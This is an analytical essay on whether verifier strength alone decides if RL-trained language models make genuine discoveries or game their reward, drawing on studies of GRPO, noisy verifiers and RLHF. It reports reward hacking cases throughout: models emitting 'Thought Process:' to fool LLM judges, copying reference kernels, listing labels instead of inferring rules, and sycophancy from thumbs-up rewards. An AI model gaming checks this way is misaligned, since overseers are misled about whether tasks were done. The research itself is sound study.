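# Counterexamples to the claim that verifier strength alone decides between discovery and gaming

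## The claim and what would count against it

Many AI systems find solutions by generating attempts and scoring them. Suppose a programmer asks a language model to write a function that sorts lists of numbers, and grades each attempt on twenty lists whose sorted versions she already has. One attempt sorts the lists, while another stores the twenty expected outputs and returns the right one for each list. Both get full marks, and she would have to test them on a new list to tell them apart.

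Her test suite is a *verifier*, meaning anything that scores a candidate solution. Proof checkers, simulators, learned models and human judges can also be verifiers. A *discovery* is a high-scoring result that achieves the intended task in a way the designers did not supply. The program that sorts just about qualifies, since the programmer supplied tests and no method. *Gaming* is a high-scoring result that fails the intended task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

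One view is that whether an optimizer makes a discovery or games the verifier depends on verifier strength, which is how reliably the verifier's score tracks success at the intended task. The boldest version of this view is that nothing else affects the outcome.

### Scores, goals and errors

Formal work on gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, distinguishes two reward functions. The *proxy reward* is the score the optimizer sees, and the *true reward* is the score a perfect judge of the intended task would give. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is very demanding. If a system can adopt any policy, meaning any rule, possibly random, for choosing what to do, then two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet the condition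 only if one of them is constant and rewards everything equally. Hardly any real verifier is strong in this sense, so anyone who credits strong verifiers with discoveries must mean something weaker by "strong".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently, counting a policy as reward hacking only when its true reward falls below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. This report applies the term "gaming" to single results, as with the two sorting programs, so a training run can contain gaming and still leave the model better than it was at the start.

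A verifier can accept a wrong solution, which is a *false positive*, or reject a right one, which is a *false negative*. A checker that compares character strings will reject either "1/2" or "0.5", although the two are equal. Some language models serving as judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, gives both examples. One study in the survey compared a rule-based checker with a language model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The rule-based checker gave 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while the language model gave 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

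Errors also differ in whether a learner can influence them. If a verifier flips a coin on one verdict in ten, its errors are *random* because they do not depend on the content of the response. A judge that approves anything opening with a certain phrase makes a *systematic* error. A learner can come to trigger wrongful approvals of this kind, or to avoid systematic wrongful rejections.

Verifier strength is easy to confuse with the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much easier it is to check a solution than to produce one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats the gap as positive when a verifier, choosing among several of a model's answers, picks a correct one more often than the model's single answer is correct. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also defines the gap for a particular generator and verifier, so it can change when either of them does. The gap is not always positive,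 and *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work on cases where models generate better than they verify.

A verifier can be weak even when checking a solution is much easier than producing one. The sorting tests run in a fraction of a second, far less time than it takes to write a sorting function, but a program that returns stored answers still passes them.

### How training against a verifier works

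Much of the recent argument concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a term introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024). The older practice was to train a language model on scores from a second model, which had itself been trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces the second model with a function that checks the response, for instance by matching its final answer against a key, and returns pass or fail. By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

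The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each response, which measures how far its reward stands above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

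Finally, GRPO adjusts the model to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. It uses the group's average reward as its estimate of the expected reward, whereas earlier methods trained a separate network to make that estimate.

If four of eight responses to a prompt pass, each pass has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard problem. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the lone success is the program that stored the expected outputs, it still gets an advantage of about 2.65, because the formula contains the verifier's score and no term for the intended task. Gupta and Joshi note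 that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### From verifier's law to a stronger claim

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed what he called verifier's law. The "ease of training AI to solve a task" is, as Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, puts it, "proportional to how verifiable the task is." He adds that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify." He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

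1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the check correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system he describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, a problem that has all five properties. He also observes that people can make a task easier to verify in advance by writing an answer key or a test suite with ample coverage.

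Karpathy made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He wrote that conventional software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. For neural networks, he calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" of whether a task can be automated. He asks that the training environment allow new attempts to begin (resettable), make many attempts practical (efficient), and let an automatic process score each one (rewardable).

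Both claims concern how easily a system can learn to score well, not whether a high score will be genuine. Of Wei's five properties, speed, scalability and continuous reward affect how much signal a learner gets per hour, and they would speed up gaming as readily as discovery. Low noise comes closest to verifier strength, and objective truth is a precondition for it. But Wei lists low noise as one of five aids to training, and he explains the law by saying that networks learn most when they can take many steps with plenty of signal in each.

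The claim is that, given a high score, a strong verifier means discovery, a weak verifier means gaming, and nothing else is needed to explain which occurred. It is limited to high scores because a search can also fail to find anything that passes, and then there is neither discovery nor gaming to explain.

Several texts come close to making this claim. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation." *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) holds that a deterministic verifier removes the danger of hacking a flawed reward model. The one failure it allows for is a solution that passes the check without being correct. Such a solution is a case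 of gaming, so the guide concedes more than its wording suggests.

The closest thing to the full claim dates from 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues wrote that an agent's creativity yields a desirable novel solution if the specification is right and can yield gaming if it is wrong. Their example of a desirable solution is Move 37, which surprised human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. But they place surprising solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell desirable ones from undesirable ones. They also think the power of the algorithm matters, so they do not treat verifier strength as the only factor. If the specification is slightly wrong, they write, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss.

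### What would count against it

The claim has two halves and a rider, and evidence could tell against any of them.

Discovery under a weak verifier would refute the half of the claim that links weak verifiers to gaming. A convincing case needs a better measure than the verifier itself, to show that the gain is real, and a solution that the designers did not supply. Weaker evidence can still be informative. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on test suites that let faulty programs through. Close to half of the reward leaked in this way went to programs with real bugs, yet the share of wrong solutions did not grow in any of the three families of runs. A weak verifier therefore need not cause runaway gaming, but the absence of runaway gaming does not establish discovery. Defenders of the claim can also reply that the tests were not weak in the relevant sense, because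 on average they still separated right solutions from wrong ones. In the model presented in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a verifier that does better than chance is enough for learning to go in the right direction.

The other half of the claim would fail if models gamed a strong verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which models had to infer a logical rule from examples, with an exact checker for the labels that the rule assigns. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels case by case without inferring the rule, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker was right about every label. A defender of the claim could again reply that a checker that can be satisfied without a rule was never a strong verifier of rule-finding, however precisely it checked labels. How convincing that reply is depends on how "strong" is defined.

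Opposite outcomes under the same verifier would show that verifier strength alone does not decide between discovery and gaming. Gupta and Joshi report ten training runs on mathematics problems against a single pass-or-fail judge, with only the random seed differing. Five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted, and this behavior set in within about 170 training steps. The other five did not collapse, but that does not mean they discovered anything, so the contrast is only between gaming and its absence.

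A second example varies the model. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task came with a reference implementation, and a 7-billion-parameter model often copied it or wrote code that fell back on it. The model could rarely write a correct kernel, so the copies were likely the only responses in a group to earn a reward, and the normalization in GRPO reinforced them disproportionately, as in the calculation above. To prevent this, the developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model. It still gamed some tasks, rewriting the trivial operations and leaving the computationally intensive ones untouched, until the developers tightened the format checks. The claim predicts the improvement from tighter checks, but the improvement from changing the model counts against it. *Kevin* gives no rates, so it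 is hard to say how much each change contributed.

The strongest counterexamples are cases where the same verifier yields both discovery and gaming, because a defender of the claim can't explain them away by revising the estimate of the verifier's strength. If only one result occurs, the defender can call a verifier strong after it yields a discovery, even if everyone had considered it weak, or call an exact checker weak after it is gamed. When both occur, any revised estimate applies to both, so strength alone can't explain why the results differ.

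A defender could answer the counterexamples by saying that a verifier's strength depends on which responses it checks, so the same program can be strong for one model and weak for another. This view has some support, since Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weaker generator and only 17% from a stronger one. But the model's tendencies and the course of its search would then help determine the verifier's strength, and the original claim was that those factors were unnecessary.

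None of this counts against the milder thesis that strength matters. Write $s$ for the verifier's strength and $z$ for everything else: the model's starting tendencies, the amount of optimization, and the candidates it happens to try. The milder thesis is that the probability of gaming, $P(\text{gaming} \mid s, z)$, falls as $s$ rises with $z$ held fixed. The bold claim is that $P(\text{gaming} \mid s, z)$ is the same for every $z$. There is decent evidence for the milder thesis. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it. Such results cannot establish the bold claim, because they vary the verifier. Testing that claim requires keeping the verifier fixed and changing the model, the amount of training or the search.

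## The case that verifier strength decides

Before language models, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton set out in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) the principle that an AI system can build and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge without human help.

Sutton's main example is chess. Many early chess programs followed hand-written rules about which kinds of move to make in which kinds of position. As the rules multiplied, they interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs needed constant repair. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through the consequences of its possible moves and scored each one, so nobody had to tell it which moves were good. But Deep Blue could not search to the end of a game. It scored distant positions with a hand-tuned function, which it could not test. The backgammon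 program TD-Gammon did assess and improve its own scoring function, which Sutton counts as a major strength.

Sutton's essay is about what limits a system's knowledge and does not discuss gaming. It supports half of the claim, that good verifiers lead to discoveries, since Deep Blue could find strong moves that no programmer had written down. Sutton does not say how good a verifier has to be, or what happens to a system whose verifier is sometimes wrong.

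### Learning from a verifier that makes mistakes

Rad and colleagues use a mathematical model of GRPO training to ask whether a verifier's errors only slow learning down (its "rate") or can change its outcome (its "fate").

The model sorts the possible responses to one prompt into good and bad, and $p$ is the probability of a bad one. The verifier accepts a bad response with probability $\delta_{FP}$ and rejects a good one with probability $\delta_{FN}$. A good response therefore earns $1-\delta_{FN}$ on average and a bad one earns $\delta_{FP}$. The difference is Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

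$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. If a verifier accepts bad responses more often than good ones, J is negative.

The verifier accepts a share $q(p) = (1-\delta_{FN}) - Jp$ of responses. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is therefore $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so a good response's average advantage exceeds a bad one's by $J/\sigma(p)$.

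To get from this gap to a change in behavior, write $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is an adjustable number inside the model. An average update changes $z$ in proportion to $-p(1-p)\,J/\sigma(p)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is there because GRPO learns by comparison, and it has little to compare when nearly all responses are good or nearly all are bad. A small change in $z$ then changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives the equation for the mass of bad responses, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

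$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

As long as the model produces some good and some bad responses, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether the share of bad responses rises or falls. If J is above 0, bad responses die out. If J is 0, their share drifts without a trend. If J is below 0, they replace the good ones, and further training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues advise developers to estimate J early, because extra computing power cannot fix a run in which J is 0 or less.

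Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones, so J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If a model is right half the time, then out of 100 responses the verifier rewards 45 of the 50 right ones and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so a right response has an average advantage of about 0.70 and a wrong one about −0.70. GRPO therefore reinforces a wrong response now and then, but over many updates it makes wrong responses rarer.

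Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", because any verifier with J above 0 leads to the same end point as a perfect one. They estimate that training takes roughly 1/J times as many steps, so a J of 0.5 about doubles the training. Their equation implies a greater slowdown late in training, because $\sigma(p)$ changes too. With the verifier in the example, cutting wrong responses from 50% to 10% takes about 1.5 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and cutting them from 50% to 1% takes about 2.6 times as long. When nearly every response is right, a perfect verifier gives nearly every response the same reward, so a rare wrong one stands out. It stands out less when the verifier also rejects a tenth of the right responses.

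This result is very useful to a defender of verifier strength because it replaces the vague word "strong" with a number that has a sharp threshold, and it explains why models can improve under fairly poor verifiers. But it leaves out the penalty that GRPO usually includes for moving too far from a reference model. When Rad and colleagues add the penalty, training no longer drives the share of bad responses to zero. It settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty, and a weaker reward signal leaves the model closer to where it started. Noise can then lower the final accuracy as well as slow training.

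### Which correct answer wins

The full model divides good and bad responses into *modes*, such as different methods of solving a problem. When J is positive, a correct mode grows if its share of the correct responses is larger than the sum of the squares of all such shares. Suppose a model proves a statement by induction in 60% of its correct responses and by direct calculation in the other 40%. The sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so induction spreads and direct calculation declines, although the verifier accepts them equally often. Eventually the correct mode with the highest starting probability displaces all the others, a result that Rad and colleagues call winner-take-all.

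In this model, J determines whether right answers beat wrong ones, but which right answer survives depends on the starting probabilities. This matters for discovery because an unusual solution will often start out less probable than a familiar one, and the familiar one then wins even under a perfect verifier.

Training cannot make a solution more likely if its starting probability is zero, because the verifier cannot reward a response that the model never writes. If every response is bad, then $1-p$ is zero, so the right side of the equation is zero and training changes nothing. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR reweights the lines of reasoning a model already has and cannot reliably add new ones. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a run that samples eight responses per prompt will almost certainly never sample a one-in-a-billion solution.

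This barrier is a problem for the bold form of the claim. If a model never produces a right answer to a prompt, every answer the verifier accepts for that prompt is a false positive, whether the verifier's J is 0.7 or 0.99. Only a verifier with no false positives avoids this problem.

### The test on code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation, with groups of eight responses and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. They got the true verdicts from test suites, then flipped some at random to set the error rate. They did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

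| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the model's prediction at every level of J. With a J of 0.7, the setting from the worked example, the run achieved 73% of the gain that perfect verdicts produced in the same number of steps. The collapse at a J of −0.1 is much larger than any of the gains, and part of it may come from the training software, which gave zero reward to responses that exceeded the length limit. Rad and colleagues suspect that this added false negatives as the model being trained got worse.

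The evidence for "rate, not fate" is thinner. All the curves with a positive J were still rising when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would have ended. A permanently lower ceiling under noise would fit the table as well as a delay. At least one result also conflicts with the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had their rewards flipped, a setting where J is 0.4 and training should only have slowed.

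In the two runs at $J = 0.3$, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their convergence rates, but those rates favor the verifier with only false positives. In their model, the share of bad responses eventually shrinks as $1/t^2$ if there are no false negatives and only as $1/t$ if there are some. The same equation fits the result better early in training. If every problem starts at the average accuracy of about 13%, the advantage gap $J/\sigma(p)$ is about 1.55 with only false negatives and about 0.68 with only false positives. Rewards are rarer in the first case, so each one has a larger effect. With groups of eight, many groups contain no reward at all, which narrows the difference but does not reverse it.

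### The ceiling on repeated sampling

False positives matter even more when there is no training. A common way to use a verifier is to keep sampling from a fixed model until something passes. The probability that the accepted response is right is then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-\delta_{FN})}{(1-p)(1-\delta_{FN}) + p\,\delta_{FP}}$$

The number of samples does not appear in this formula, so drawing more samples raises the chance that some response passes without raising the chance that a passing response is right. With the verifier from the worked example, 82% of accepted responses are right if the model is right half the time, 33% if it is right 10% of the time, and about 4% if it is right 1% of the time. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this limit and concludes that, with an imperfect verifier, no amount of resampling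 will let a weak model match a sufficiently strong one.

False negatives impose no such ceiling, because they only increase the number of samples needed. The code experiment's two verifiers with a J of 0.3 would give very different results for a model that is right 10% of the time. Every response accepted by the verifier that makes only false negatives would be right, compared with about 14% for the one that makes only false positives. Defending the claim that verifier strength decides the outcome of this kind of search therefore requires a definition of strength that counts false positives more heavily than J does.

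### Rule-based checkers and learned judges

DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided neural reward models because of reward hacking. This is less of a danger with rule-based checks, which rarely accept a wrong answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they recognize only 86% to 93% of correct answers.

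*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) goes further, arguing that a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. If that is right, verifiers of this kind are immune to gaming, and the best policy is to use them for as many tasks as possible. The argument is strong for the property being checked, since no confident wording will get an invalid proof past a sound proof checker. It is weaker where that property falls short of the intended task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), which reports the logic benchmark where models listed labels without finding the rule, attributes the problem to unstated assumptions about what counts as correct.

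J alone does not explain why DeepSeek's developers had trouble with learned reward models. In the MATH-500 comparison mentioned earlier, the rule-based checker has a J of about 0.90 and the language model about 0.50. Both are well above 0, so Rad and colleagues' model predicts that training on either would succeed, though about half as fast with the language model.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, the response and a reference answer, and had only to decide whether the response matched the reference. During training the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the experimenters then gave the model 5,000 separate questions, 94.26% of its outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:"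 and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such responses on a range of judges, using questions from five benchmarks. The responses were a blank space, single punctuation marks, and openers such as "Solution". On average, LLaMA3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%, though Claude accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the questions from one mathematics benchmark. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted the responses more often than those with 7 to 14 billion, which combined good accuracy with few false positives.

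Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept empty responses because they solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own answer instead of the response. When the researchers removed the question from the judge's prompt, the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, fell from 87.6% to zero. They also reduced the errors by training a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 ordinary grading examples and 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labeled as wrong. This judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and still agreed closely with human graders.

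These repairs fit the view that verifier strength decides between discovery and gaming, since changing the judge closed the loophole in each case. However, the repaired judges were tested only on a fixed list of attacks. A model training against a repaired judge could still find an attack that was not on the list.

### Errors that ignore what the response contains

The judge in the collapsed run, Qwen2.5-72B, was good at grading ordinary responses. On 500 responses that Zhao and colleagues also graded by hand, its agreement with the human verdicts was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who estimated J from ordinary responses, as Rad and colleagues recommend, would have found it well above zero and started training.

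The way the run collapsed also doesn't fit the model. When J is positive, the equations spread the remaining bad responses more and more evenly across the different kinds of mistake, so no single wrong answer can take over, but in this run one did almost completely.

The model rules this out because it assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is right or wrong, so every wrong response is equally likely to be accepted. The experimenters made this true in the code experiment by flipping verdicts at random. Real verifiers' errors are not random in this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight responses to one prompt had a correlation of 0.53, where independent errors would give 0, although the prompt's shared difficulty may explain part of that correlation. A judge that approves "Thought Process:" makes a systematic error. *Verifier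 Errors in RLVR* (2026) also describes training as a continuous flow and derives conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls.

A small change to the worked example can produce this. The verifier still accepts 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones, so J is still 0.7. But 1% of the wrong responses now open with a phrase that the verifier always accepts, and it accepts about 19% of the other wrong responses. Responses with the phrase earn an average reward of 1, while right responses earn 0.9. GRPO therefore gives responses with the phrase a higher average advantage, and they become more likely for as long as the model keeps producing them. If they replace all other wrong responses, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to −0.1, even though the verifier hasn't changed. How long that takes depends on how often the model used the phrase at the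 start.

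## Language models that improved under noisy or learned rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that first turned language models into usable assistants, shows that weak verifiers do not always lead to gaming. It trains a language model on a *reward model*'s predictions of what people prefer. People disagree with one another, and the reward model adds its own errors, some of them systematic. RLHF has still produced real improvements, and recent experiments have measured how much error such training can tolerate.

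### Learning from human comparisons

Researchers used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games before they applied it to language models. In the system that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two clips of the learner's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model assigns a number to every moment of a clip. Its training assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

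$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals differ by 1, the better clip should win about 73% of the time. The formula also gets an adjustment for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people slip even when the difference is obvious. While the learner trains to maximize the predicted reward, its newest clips go to the person for comparison, and the answers update the reward model.

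Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, but had no clear way to write a formula that rewarded them. After 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. This fits the definition of a discovery fairly well, since the experimenters supplied judgments but no method. The evidence of success is a video, and the people who made the comparisons also judged the result. Better evidence comes from eight robotics tasks with known rewards that the learner never saw. With 700 human comparisons per task, the learner nearly matched one trained on the true reward, though each task had only one run with human feedback.

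In the same experiments, the learner playing Pong sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. This failure occurred when the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. The comparisons were simulated from the game's own score, so human error can't explain it. The reward model was scoring later behavior that was absent from its training data.

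Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. Their rankings agreed 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on these rankings predicted the contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors whose rankings had been left out of training with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model was therefore about as reliable as one more contractor. Guessing would give 50%, so if the errors fell evenly in both directions, 72.4% corresponds to a J of about 0.45.

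Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Some of that gain came from imitating the example answers, so InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against a model trained only on those examples better measures what the learned reward added.

But the reward model predicted contractors' approval, which was also the main test, so a model that had learned to please people without becoming more useful would still do well. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. That makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had only learned the quirks of a few individuals, but it could still have exploited a weakness most people share. The results on accuracy are harder to explain this way. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative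 answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its size. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

A reward of the same general kind went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In a post that May, it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automated tests and trials with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

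This episode mostly supports the claim about verifier strength. Contractors who rank answers under detailed instructions probably judge quality better than users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the weaker verifier came with the worse result. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the user ratings contributed. Ouyang and colleagues also penalized InstructGPT for moving away from its starting model, to limit overoptimization of the reward model, so the quality of that reward may not explain all of the improvement.

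### Noise added on purpose

The effect of verifier errors is easier to isolate when an experimenter adds them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an open language model, on Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of short programming tasks with three tests each. A response earned the fraction of tests it passed, or −0.25 if it contained no properly marked block of code. The researchers flipped some of the test results during training, then graded the trained model on 90 other problems using the true results.

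GRPO compares 16 responses to the same prompt, so each prompt produces a grid of test results with one row per response and one column per test. Plesner and colleagues flipped the results in four ways: by single cell, by row, by column, or across the whole grid. Each result has the same chance of being wrong under all four. When that chance was 10%, the best scores during training were as follows.

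| What flips together | Runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (true results) | 4 | 0.900 |
| The whole grid | 6 | 0.891 |
| One test, for all responses | 2 | 0.893 |
| One response, on all tests | 2 | 0.864 |
| Each result separately | 2 | 0.854 |

Flipping the whole grid does little damage because it preserves the contrast between responses. If every reward $r_i$ becomes $1 - r_i$, every advantage changes sign, so with flips at rate $p$ the expected advantage is

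$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

Suppose that one of the 16 responses is right and the rest fail every test. With whole-grid flips at 10%, nine times out of ten the right response is the only one rewarded. If each response's verdict flips separately, the right one is still rewarded nine times out of ten, but an average of 1.5 of the 15 wrong ones are rewarded too. The table has too few runs to show how large the difference is, though a second model, GLM4 9B, also did better when flips covered the whole group.

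The experimenters then raised the rate of whole-grid flips. After training on true results, the score averaged over two late checkpoints was 0.890, up from 0.487 before training. Scores stayed within one point of 0.890 at every noise rate tested up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it accounts only for variation between training runs, not for the choice of the 90 problems.

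At 40% noise the best score fell to 0.817, and at 50% to 0.599. Test results that flip half the time carry no information on average, so the remaining improvement at 50% probably came from the penalty for missing code, which the experimenters never flipped. Some of the improvement in the other runs may also have come from better formatting. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot fully separate formatting gains from other gains using their records.

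These runs show that a sizable error rate doesn't have to lead to gaming, but they don't count against the view that verifier strength decides the outcome. Symmetric flips at rate $p$ give $J = 1 - 2p$, so a verifier with 20% noise still has a J of 0.6, and Rad and colleagues' model predicts learning in the right direction. A learner also can't game random noise.

Two results fit that view less well. The four kinds of noise in the table have the same error rate, and so the same J, but they seem to do different amounts of damage. The second result comes from the study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards of 30% of questions were flipped. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B trained in that study with 40% flipped and still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. The model with the noisier verifier did far better, so something other than the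 verifier must explain the difference.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, achieving about 93% of the gain from running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges approved over 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one approved were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run, and the two graded different programs, so the comparison can't identify which property of the judges mattered.

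The ranking of the two judges fits the verifier view. The 4-billion-parameter run is harder for that view to explain, because the model's score rose well above its starting value of 0.487 and then fell under the same judge. Counting every verifier with a J above 0 as strong would not solve this problem, since the judge that approved "Thought Process:" would then count as strong too.

### Wrong programs that pass every time

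The test suites in real programming datasets make a different sort of error. A suite that accepts a faulty program once will accept it every time, so the error never averages out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured how such errors affect training. Some runs were rewarded for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the others for passing a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both groups used the same 250 training tasks, model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO.

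The runs with the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 other tasks, graded with the larger set of tests, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin set before the experiment. Almost all the extra reward was therefore inflation, and it did little or no measurable harm. But the gains from training were small, at 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second set of problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and a half of those gains.

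An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests then found that 47.57% were truly wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest were often acceptable programs that failed because the new tests rejected correct code, used inputs the task didn't allow, or required one convention among several. An early version of the audit put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%, and the figure fell as the rules for excusing a program expanded. Two other model families gave 45.37% and 62.78%.

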